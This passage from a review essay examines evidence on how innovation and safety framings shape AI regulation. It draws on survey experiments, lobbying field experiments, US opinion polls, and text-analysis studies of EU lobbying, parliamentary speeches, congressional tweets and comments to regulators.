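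The wording of the choice may also favor safety. "People's safety against AI harms" mentions the people who benefit, but "technological innovation in AI" doesn't. An advocate of innovation would talk about cures or wages. Lundgren and Tallberg foresaw that innovation might seem more abstract, so they listed concrete benefits in the introductory text. This probably helped, but the labels were what people saw when they chose.

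Respondents also could not reject regulation altogether, since the innovation proposal was itself a set of rules. They rated even the less popular features above the midpoint. Opponents of a bill, however, usually want no bill or a later one. On a separate question, agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 out of 7 across the seven countries, from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. People who agree in general may still dislike a given bill once they hear what it costs.

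Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American emphasis on innovation and market-led governance is out of line with public preferences, including those of Americans, and their data support this. Whether the mismatch matters for legislation depends on how many people would change their vote over AI, and a forced choice between two invented proposals cannot measure that.

### Emails to state legislators

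Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested arguments on lawmakers at work. In late 2021, they and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Each office received one of six messages, which contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only background about the think tank. Each type was framed around either technological competition or ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

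Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, which they treat as equally effective. They also found no difference between the competition and ethics frames, regardless of political party.

The percentages are relative to the control group. If 5 in every 100 control offices had engaged, for example, a 28 percent increase would mean 6.4 in every 100, and a 34 percent increase would mean 6.7. The experiment measured a change in attention, which can be worthwhile when an email costs almost nothing to send, but it does not show that a third more legislators took an interest in AI.

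The competitiveness frame, which emphasized rivalry with China, was not especially effective at attracting state legislators in 2021. This is evidence against the idea that only economic arguments get legislators' attention, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a bill. The person who clicked may have been an aide, and an office can open a fact sheet to argue with it. The competition email also did not ask anyone to oppose a rule, and a legislator worried about China might favor strict rules or none.

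Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more. So did offices in states with no previous AI legislation, probably because the subject was newer to them. The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT's release made AI a familiar subject, and legislators may respond differently now that they hear about it every week.

### Briefings, lobbyists and votes

Political scientists' experiments on other subjects have come closer to measuring effects on legislation. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), a staff member of the Veterans Caucus in a state legislature privately briefed legislators on bills that Zelizer had selected at random. Legislators were 60 percent more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had been briefed on it, a rise of about 5 percentage points.

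Most of the briefings were favorable, but one was critical because the bill had a drafting flaw. Legislators who heard the critical briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill and less likely to vote for it. Evidence from a randomized experiment of an effect on recorded votes is rare, although this result comes from a single bill.

The briefings also pushed legislators further apart, because those already inclined to support a bill became supporters while those disinclined stayed unconvinced. Such information mostly helps people act on their existing leanings, so if many members of a legislature already lean toward an industry's view, accurate information that favors the industry could add votes without converting any opponents.

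*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether lobbyists could do what the staff member had done, through four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018. The lobbyists chose legislation that mattered to them and gave policy information to randomly selected legislators.

| Legislators | Lobbyist | Contact | Sign of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 in a southeastern state | Volunteer advocate for veterans | Meeting in person | Cosponsoring a bill |
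| 210 in a northeastern state | Private college's own lobbyist | Emails | Tweeting support |
| 206 in the same northeastern state, a year later | The same lobbyist | Emails and post | Tweeting support |
| 196 in the same northeastern state | President of a trade association of colleges | Emails | Tweeting support |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. In three of the experiments, legislators assigned to receive the lobbyist's information were 1 to 3 percentage points less supportive than the control group, differences small enough to be due to chance. In the trade association's experiment, nobody in either group tweeted about the program.

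The veterans experiment is the most informative because a legislative staff member gave some legislators the same information that the advocate gave others. Support was more than 10 points higher among legislators assigned to the staff member than in the control group. Part of that gap arose because the staff member happened to brief legislators on two bills that were already popular. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, about 4 points remained. The advocate had strong relationships in the legislature and met 22 of the 24 assigned members in person, so lack of access cannot explain the difference. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates.

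Brodeur and colleagues found almost no such effect among citizens, who reacted similarly whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. But neither messenger had an obvious stake in the message, whereas legislators know that a lobbyist wants something. If legislators apply the same caution to technology bills, they should give more weight to a warning about lost innovation from a committee's analyst than from a company that would have to obey the rule.

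The tweets are weaker evidence because legislators tweeted their support so rarely that small changes in opinion would be hard to detect. The college's lobbyist asked every legislator in the two experiments to tweet, but sent a research sheet on the programs only to the randomly selected ones. Legislators who were not selected in either year tweeted their support 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.2 percent for those selected in one year and 1.2 percent for those selected in both. Still, Camp and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Grose and colleagues, in which lobbying raised legislators' public support on social media by 12 percentage points, and an effect of that size would have shown up. In that experiment, lobbying the legislators' aides worked when the lobbyist took them to dinner and failed when they talked in the capitol.

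All four experiments concerned lobbyists who wanted members to endorse a veterans' bill or spending on higher education. Companies that oppose a technology bill often have an easier task, since they may need to persuade only the chair of one committee. The researchers could not randomize contact with people in that position. The college's lobbyist insisted on contacting party leaders regardless, so Camp and colleagues left them out, and the trade association's experiment excluded chamber leaders and key committee leaders. The lobbyists also made their case after sponsors had largely settled the text, so the experiments could not measure the effect of an argument that persuaded a sponsor to drop a penalty while drafting the bill.

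## Opinion polls on AI safety and leadership

Lobbyists on both sides of the AI debate can cite polls when they tell legislators that the public agrees with them. Those who stress the race with China can cite a 2025 survey in which 72 percent of Americans rated US leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who want safety rules can cite another 2025 survey, in which 80 percent wanted to keep such rules even if that slowed AI development. Both results are probably sound, but the pollsters asked different questions, and the wording of a question can frame an issue just as a speech can.

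### Rating one goal at a time

The 72 percent figure comes from a survey of 2,000 adults by the research organization RAND in the spring of 2025. RAND asked how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use", and 37 percent gave the top rating. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race.

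The question uses the competitiveness frame, since it mentions world leadership but not what the country might have to give up for it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that on a question closer to the precaution frame, 78 percent of the same respondents gave at least a 6 to the importance of having the most capable AI systems "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". Few people would object to an overseer described as "responsible". Since 72 percent rated leadership highly and 78 percent rated oversight highly, at least half the sample did both.

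The headline also depends on which answers a pollster counts as support. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 43 percent thought US leadership in AI was extremely or very important, which looks like much weaker support than RAND found. But another 34 percent called it somewhat important, so a lobbyist could instead cite a total of 77 percent.

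Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called leadership in AI extremely or very important. The age gap was wider, with 56 percent of people 65 and older and 26 percent of those under 30 giving those answers.

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults how important several goals were. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half gave that rating to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that Democrats and Republicans gave innovation similar importance but disagreed more about competition with other countries, so the competitiveness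 frame divides the public by party more than the innovation-penalty frame does.

### Choosing between rules and the lead

People can rate every goal highly, so pollsters have to make them choose to find out which goal they would put first. Gallup did this in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, and Vigers and Lall reported the results in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll that interviewed 1,002 registered voters in May 2026. RMG Research questioned 1,000 registered voters online in March 2026 for Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026).

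| Poll | Choice | For rules | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Fox News (Balara) | Regulation should put the public interest first, or innovation first | 80% | 19% | none reported |
| RMG Research (Napolitan News Service) | The bigger risk is limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead | 43% | 33% | 23% |

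Gallup asked respondents to choose between *maintaining* rules and losing them, although the United States had no general AI safety law. Fox News set innovation against "the public interest", which sounds good by definition. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment had a milder version of the same problem. RMG Research described both options as risks and named China. It found much lower support for rules and reported many people as unsure. These polls differ in date, sample and method as well as wording, so the 37-point gap can't be attributed to any one phrase. Isolating the effect of a phrase would take a randomized experiment.

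*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll by Change Research that also named China. Most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might cede its lead. Republicans were less favorable than Democrats or independents, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. RMG's result differs from this one less than it appears to. Without the unsure respondents, its 43 to 33 split becomes 57 to 43, so pressing undecided people to choose can turn a plurality into a majority.

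Whether pollsters offer an unsure option therefore matters. Eileen Yam of Pew said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that Pew often offers one on AI questions, and that around a fifth of people choose it on some of them.

RMG Research also found an unusual party pattern: 48 percent of Republicans called limited regulation the bigger risk, compared with 42 percent of Democrats. With perhaps a few hundred people in each group, the six-point gap could be due to chance.

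People can want the United States to lead in AI and still favor safety when a poll makes them choose, without contradicting themselves. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent would keep safety rules even if AI development slowed, so at least 59 percent must have said both. Change Research found the same combination in March 2025, when a majority of 2,299 voters wanted to protect America's lead and a majority also preferred stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive. In Chong and Druckman's terms, these respondents give some weight to leadership and more to safety.

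In Pew's June survey, 36 percent believed that China was ahead in AI, 12 percent believed that the United States was, and 33 percent were unsure. Warnings about losing the lead should be less persuasive to people who think the United States has already lost it.

In February 2024, pollsters asked 3,610 registered voters to judge arguments for and against several AI proposals. Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that regulation would stifle innovation, but larger majorities of both parties found the supporting arguments convincing. So a voter can find the innovation argument convincing and still support regulation.

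### Sponsors with a stake

Some of the most lopsided results come from organizations that campaign for AI rules. In its *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked 750 Republican voters whether the government should be able to delay the release of a new AI system if national security experts determined that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. Eighty-one percent said yes and 8 percent said no. But the question describes a case in which experts have already found the danger, whereas the precaution frame concerns what to do before anyone has. The result is therefore weak evidence of support for a law that makes companies test systems in case they are dangerous.

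The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which also favors regulation, asked respondents to choose between "guardrails" and no regulation. In AIPI's *New Polling*, 81 percent of respondents in states with competitive Senate races chose guardrails and 6 percent chose no regulation. In an earlier AIPI poll, which TIME reported in 2024, three-quarters of voters in each party preferred a careful approach over racing for extremely powerful AI. The careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so the question presented national security, normally the race frame's main appeal, as a reason to go slowly.

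In March, Jones (2026) reported for Semafor on a poll by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations with an interest in copyright. According to *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that America should lead China in technology. The poll measured support for each statement separately, so it is weaker evidence of how people would settle a conflict between them than Change Research's forced choice.

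A poll from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, shows how much the subject of a question matters. In 2025 Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, which the group called on it to drop in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Nearly three in five likely voters opposed the ban, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). When asked about state laws to protect children's safety and privacy online, 81 percent said Congress should not block them. Neither result is false, but the second is about protecting children, so a lobbyist who quotes it alone overstates opposition to the ban as a whole.

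Public Citizen, a consumer group, is also an interested party, and it chose which polls to include. Another poll on its list, by YouGov for the Institute for Family Studies, found 57 percent against preemption and 19 percent for it. The question concerned preemption through a military spending bill, so some opponents may have disliked the method. Gallup and Fox News also found that the public prefers rules, so sponsors did not invent that preference, but the advocates' wording probably inflates the size of the majority.

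### Pace and the overall mood

Two polls with different wordings found nearly the same majority saying AI is developing too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64 percent thought so, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, when respondents could also answer "not sure", 63 percent said too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Sixteen percent were not sure, but the option seems to have drawn few people away from the majority.

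The party gap is less stable. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. A later AP-NORC poll found 76 and 54 percent. Between the two polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and President Trump objected that it would help China. Republicans may have followed Trump, but the polls also used different samples and questions.

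Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, examines whether wording changes the overall picture of opinion on AI. Roser compared five surveys for Our World in Data, keeping only those that recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can join are less reliable. In one such opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked a random sample.

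In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI. In Pew's, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent said more harm while 34 percent said more good. The negative share was almost the same in both, so the middle answer may mainly attract people who would otherwise lean positive.

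Opinion is more evenly divided on some other questions. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people through online panels in March and found 44 percent optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent pessimistic, although 57 percent thought it was moving too fast. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that 48 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms and 52 percent thought the reverse. Yet only 9 percent of its respondents wanted minimal regulation. People can want AI regulated without disliking it, so a poll about attitudes toward AI is a poor substitute for a poll about a bill.

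### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Polls of officials are rarer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

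Sixty-two percent of these officials expected AI to be good for American innovation, and 72 percent favored rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's effects but differed more over policy, which in the weights model is mainly a difference in weights.

Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes of the rise, and the officials had little at stake. Fifty-seven percent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to do so. State legislators who face an actual bill and pressure from lobbyists may answer differently. The survey suggests that many local politicians, including Republicans, were open to regulation before the main AI safety bills appeared.

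### From a majority to a law

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, despite these majorities. One reason may be that few people vote on the issue, though pollsters disagree about how much it matters to them. Blue Rose Research found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. But experts told The Verge before the midterms that AI was not yet among the issues voters bring up first, according to a summary by AI Directory. Both could be right if people rank AI highly when a pollster mentions it but seldom bring it up themselves. To win votes on AI, a candidate needs voters who care enough to bring it up themselves.

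Voters also have trouble rewarding or punishing a party over AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. In March, The Washington Times (2026) reported a similarly close NBC News poll, with 20 percent for the Republicans and 19 percent for the Democrats.

These polls cannot show whether AI decided any votes in the November 2026 midterms, because they predate the election. Fortune reported that data centers were prominent in several major races, but a vote against a data center may be about electricity bills or land. Claims that AI won or lost someone a seat are guesses unless researchers ask people after the election why they voted as they did, or compare districts where the candidates disagreed about AI safety with similar districts where they did not.

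The majority for regulation also divides over who should regulate. Among Verasight's respondents, 43 percent gave the main responsibility for AI safety to the companies, 28 percent to the government and 26 percent to an independent body. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust to manage advanced AI, the most common answer was "None of the above". Fox News found in January 2026 that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A legislator can agree with the public that AI needs rules and still oppose any particular bill over its choice of regulator.

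Even a popular bill can be blocked at a veto point, and the companies it would regulate lobby and spend on campaigns. Polls that count everyone equally don't measure how much more effort these companies make than most voters do. Such polls may also understate the pressure for regulation, since Verasight found that 71 percent of primary voters wanted significant regulation, compared with 57 percent of its whole sample. A member of Congress in a safe seat has more to fear from primary voters than from the general electorate, but only if a challenger raises AI regulation as an issue.

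## Measuring frames in lobbying, parliaments and social media

Nobody assigns arguments at random in a real legislative fight, so researchers collect what lobbyists, politicians and members of the public wrote or said, count the frames, and check whether those who used a frame got more of what they wanted. Unlike most experiments, these studies cover real laws and professional lobbyists. But frames vary along with other things that affect a law, so a link between a frame and a result has several possible explanations.

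### Turning text into counts

The traditional method is hand coding, in which people read each text and label it according to written rules. The *Policy Frames Codebook*, which researchers used for news stories, allows several frames in one sentence but has coders choose one primary frame for the whole story, usually the one readers are most likely to remember. Its economics frame covers any cost, benefit or other financial implication. A start-up's complaint about compliance costs and a union's warning about lost wages would both count as economic, so a tally of that frame does not show which side is ahead.

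The choice of texts also affects the count. *Media coverage and public debate on the precautionary principle* (2019), by a European research team for RECIPES, covers 538 articles that mentioned the principle in *Le Monde*, the *Guardian* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* between 2000 and 2018. Few connected precaution with innovation, and the phrase "innovation principle" appeared in only four articles in the three papers. Yet a quick search of Politico for the phrase produced 240 hits. An argument may be common among officials and lobbyists without reaching most newspaper readers. The team acknowledged that much of its coding was subjective.

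Hand coding is slow as well. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers six US Senate hearings on AI oversight, which one researcher coded in passages of about three lines. That method is impractical for millions of tweets. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, instead counted a text under a frame if it contained at least one word from that frame's keyword list.

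Keyword matching is easy to apply and consistent, but it finds too many frames in long texts, since a long article on AI will probably contain a word from every list. By this method, 90 percent of the *New York Times* articles that Schiff collected on AI used an innovation frame, 69 percent a competition frame and 68 percent an ethics frame. Keyword matching also cannot distinguish a senator who warns that a bill will destroy innovation from one who denies it.

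Language models can classify text by its meaning, but their results depend on the categories researchers give them. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on proposed US regulations, uses a small OpenAI model to assign each claim in a comment to one of 12 frames. The economic frame includes costs, jobs and competitiveness, and the national security frame includes foreign threats, so a warning about losing to China could fit either. There is no separate frame for warnings about lost inventions.

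Careful researchers check a model's coding against that of people. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) had a Google model code parliamentary speeches without telling it the speaker's party. On 538 speeches, it agreed with a human coder 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. On 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, it agreed with a second coder 85.8 percent of the time.

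### Who wins and loses in Brussels

Researchers also need to measure who won. Among these studies, *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) has the most exact measure. It does not code frames, but its results are relevant because the groups that warn about the cost of a rule are mostly businesses.

They interviewed European Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and identified 112 disputed issues. On each issue, the officials placed every group's preferred policy on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and the reversion point, which is the policy that would apply if the proposal failed. A group's success is then

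success = |preferred policy − reversion point| − |preferred policy − outcome|

A positive score means the law moved policy closer to what the group wanted. On a proposal about tire noise, tire and car manufacturers wanted no tighter limits (0), which was also the reversion point, the policy that would apply if no law passed. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger car tires (100). The final law was at about 75 on this scale, so the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75 and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = +75.

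Over all issues, citizen groups, such as environmental and consumer organizations, did much better than businesses.

| Average success score | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −1.8 | +25.2 |
| Groups far apart | −8.7 | +28.1 |
| Groups close together | +9.6 | +15.8 |
| European Parliament shares the decision | −2.6 | +30.8 |
| European Parliament is mostly just consulted | +23.6 | +14.1 |

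After adjusting for other factors, including a group's distance from the Commission's position and its technical knowledge, Dür and colleagues predicted that 47 percent of business actors and 77 percent of citizen groups would gain. Business did best on quiet issues and where the Parliament had little power.

Dür and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by who sets the agenda. The Commission wants to pass laws and avoids proposing ones that will fail. Of the 125 proposals it introduced in 2008, only 8 had lapsed or been withdrawn when the researchers checked. Most businesses were defending the status quo against a proposal that already had enough support to pass. In the United States, by contrast, the status quo usually survives. Businesses arguing that a law would reduce innovation could therefore win more often in Washington than in Brussels, even if the argument persuaded nobody in either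 place.

The score can record a loss for a business whose arguments softened the law. About 36 percent of business actors wanted exactly the reversion point, so the best they could score was 0. If such a firm's warnings persuaded lawmakers to cut a rule from 80 to 30, the firm would still score −30. Businesses probably did win some such concessions, since the median outcome was 50 and the Commission's median position was 70. Dür and colleagues found the same advantage for citizen groups after dropping the groups that could not gain, so this feature of the score does not explain their result.

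They also mostly chose proposals that at least two leading newspapers had mentioned, which leaves out many of the quiet issues where business tends to do well. They began counting when the Commission published a proposal, so a frame that persuaded officials to propose nothing would not appear in their data.

### Speaking with one voice

Dür and colleagues found that lobbying groups with more allies were no more successful than those with fewer, and if anything slightly less so. One possible reason, from research on frames, is that allies help more when they make the same argument.

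In *Framing by the Flock* (2019), the political scientists Junk and Rasmussen examined lobbying on 50 issues in Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They coded newspaper articles for whether more than 600 businesses, unions and other groups justified their positions by citing safety, the economy, the environment, rights or another priority. They compared those arguments with whether each group got the policy it wanted.

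The frames used by a lobbyist's whole camp had a significant effect on the lobbyist's success, but the lobbyist's own choice of frame did not. Predicted success rose from 26 percent in the least unified camp to 65 percent in the most unified, where unity means that members keep stressing the same frame. A member's predicted success was 63 percent when the frame that the camp promoted most came to dominate the debate, compared with 41 percent when another frame dominated.

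These differences are large, but 26 and 65 percent are the extremes, and most camps fall in between. The result for individual lobbyists fits the experiments by Camp and colleagues, in which single lobbyists gave legislators information with no detectable effect.

The finding suggests that supporters of a technology law could be at a disadvantage. Companies that oppose an AI bill can all talk about innovation, whereas its supporters may include parents worried about chatbots, unions worried about jobs and scientists worried about catastrophe. The supporters may be more numerous but less unified. However, Junk and Rasmussen's categories were broad. Their coding would probably count both "This will kill start-ups" and "China will overtake us" as economic arguments, so their results cannot show whether the innovation-penalty frame works better than the competitiveness frame.

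Newspaper coverage is also an imperfect record of lobbying. Many groups make their case in private meetings, and journalists decide whom to quote. A camp may look unified because reporters kept quoting the same kind of remark.

### Why the frame may not be the cause

In *Framing in context*, Klüver, Mahoney and Opper (2015) studied more than 3,000 interest groups in 44 EU policy debates and argued that groups tailor their frames to the European Commission department drafting the proposal. A chemical company, for example, might talk about jobs to the industry department and about cleaner production to the environment department.

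If lobbyists choose frames they expect to work, successful lobbyists will tend to have used certain frames even if the frames had no effect. Suppose there are 100 proposed rules. Officials are worried about economic growth when they consider 50 of them, and opponents of those rules win 70 percent of the time, whatever they say. On the other 50, opponents win 30 percent of the time, again whatever they say. Opponents can sense the mood, so they stress innovation on 40 of the first group and only 10 of the second. They then win 62 percent of the time when they stress innovation and 38 percent when they don't, even though the frame has no effect.

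| | Rules | Opponents win | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents stress innovation | 40 + 10 = 50 | 28 + 3 = 31 | 62% |
| Opponents argue something else | 10 + 40 = 50 | 7 + 12 = 19 | 38% |

In this example, the innovation frame appears to add 24 percentage points even though it has no effect. Junk and Rasmussen found a difference of about that size when a camp's frame dominated the debate. Their finding may still be real, but the example shows that this kind of strategic choice could produce one like it. Adjusting statistically for officials' mood would solve the problem, but researchers rarely have a good measure of it.

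Success can also affect framing. When a government begins to favor one side, more groups may join that side and repeat the argument officials already seem to like, while members of the losing side may try other arguments or seek separate deals. By the time researchers count the articles, the winners look unified and the losers divided, partly because groups were responding to who was winning.

Money or a strong common interest can produce the same pattern by helping a camp both agree on a message and win.

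Dated texts can show whether officials changed their position during a debate. Klüver and Mahoney (2015), in *Measuring interest group framing strategies in public policy debates*, used software to identify frames in position papers and official documents from two European debates, one on the environment and one on transport. They judged a frame's effectiveness by how far decision-makers moved toward the group's position during the debate. This rules out cases where officials agreed with the group from the beginning, but officials could still have moved because of an election, a new cost estimate or pressure from a national government.

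### Tweets about AI

Schiff, one of the two researchers who emailed state legislators about AI, used timing to study who leads whom. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. He sorted them into an innovation frame about AI's economic potential, an ethics frame about harms such as bias and threats to rights, and a competition frame about rivals, above all China. He then estimated how much more members of Congress tweeted in weeks when the public tweeted more than usual. A typical rise in public tweeting (one standard deviation) went with these changes in Congress:

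| Tweets by members of Congress | Average week | Increase | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | +1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation frame | 2.28 | +0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics frame | 1.98 | +0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition frame | 0.81 | +0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on ethics or competition. The influence seems to run mainly from the public to Congress, because a similar rise in congressional tweeting raised public tweeting by only 2.4 percent. He found a similar pattern in a model that included the *New York Times* and used past weeks to predict later ones. In that model, public attention accounted for about 9 or 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention.

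The estimated effect is about half an extra tweet a week for innovation and a quarter of one for ethics. The ethics estimate is too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the one for innovation, so the contrast between the two is weaker than the p-values suggest. The estimate for competition is close to zero.

Members of Congress took up ethics without needing public pressure. Almost none of their AI tweets used the ethics frame in 2017, but about half did by the end of 2019, more than used the innovation frame. The competition frame also grew, from almost none to about a quarter, and Schiff suggests that politicians may listen to military and foreign policy experts on competition.

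People who use the hashtag #AI are also a poor sample of the public, and Schiff thinks their interest in innovation probably reflects who they are. Outside events are another difficulty, because a big product launch could lead both these users and members of Congress to tweet in the same week. His innovation frame also differs from the innovation-penalty frame, since a tweet that praised AI for raising productivity would count whether or not its author opposed regulation. The study measures what members of Congress paid attention to, several years before they considered most of the bills on frontier models.

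### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg studied a later period, January 2023 to April 2026, and a much larger body of text. They gathered 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments and used keywords in many languages to find 19,411 that might concern AI. They then used a language model to pick out 5,317 about AI and work, and to record whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers and what the speaker wanted governments to do.

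In speeches about AI and work, members of parliament proposed enabling and investing in AI more than twice as often as regulating and restricting it (55.2 percent of proposed responses against 21.8 percent). Training made up 20.6 percent and compensation for people who lose out 2.3 percent. By contrast, the citizens in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey preferred safety to innovation. But these speeches are only a small part of the debate over AI, and a member who wants investment may also want strict safety rules. The researchers allowed for such combinations by coding up to two responses per speech.

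The parties differed mainly in how they described the problem. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear position presented AI as a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right speakers presented it as an opportunity 80 to 86 percent of the time. The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but proposed enabling AI more often than regulating it.

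Speakers who saw a threat usually called for regulation, and speakers who saw an opportunity nearly always called for investment, as one would expect from Entman's definition. But a party that already wants investment, perhaps because of its ties to business, has a reason to describe AI as an opportunity, so the speeches alone can't show whether the frame led to the policy position or followed from it.

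Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties presented AI as an opportunity more often than opposition parties, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. They do not claim that entering government changes a party's view. Researchers could test this by following parties that won or lost power during the period. If those parties' language changed when they entered or left government, that would suggest that some of what politicians say about AI depends on whether their party governs.

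### Evidence in comments to regulators

Lobbyists also argue in writing when US federal agencies ask for comments on a proposed rule or a policy question. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 40 such requests on AI from 10 agencies, with 2,664 comments left after they removed very short ones and copies from mass campaigns. They used a language model to find the sources each commenter cited, so they measured the evidence behind the arguments rather than the frames.

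The comments gave little support to the version of the capture argument in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society organizations 2.3 times as many and government bodies 2.2 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses cited websites far more often than research or law.

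Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited 1.7 times as many sources as the businesses did, and more than three times as many legal sources. Companies may leave the legal argument to their associations, so looking only at the comments companies sign probably underestimates the work behind their side's case.

Commenters of all kinds cited their own organization's work. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a question for further study. AI researchers in general publish preprints, so citing them is not a sign of bad faith.

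A thinly sourced comment can still be effective. Tran and colleagues did not record whether each commenter wanted stricter or looser rules. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. The value of citations may depend on who is reading. Druckman and Bolsen found that citing a scientific finding made an argument only slightly more persuasive to citizens, but in a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

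Researchers disagree about how much public comments change federal rules. Some of the studies that Tran and colleagues review found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have more influence than other commenters. Studies that used software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules found weak links at best. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-funded groups. Love argues that agencies do this because they want a record that will survive a lawsuit.

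## Three US cases in which the innovation argument prevailed

Counts of tweets and comments cover many proposals, but they rarely show why a particular bill changed. A case study can come closer, because drafts, letters, hearings and votes are dated. If a committee cut a provision before anyone complained that it would slow research, the complaint cannot have caused the cut. Framing is at least a plausible cause if the cut came a few weeks after the complaint and members cited the complaint.

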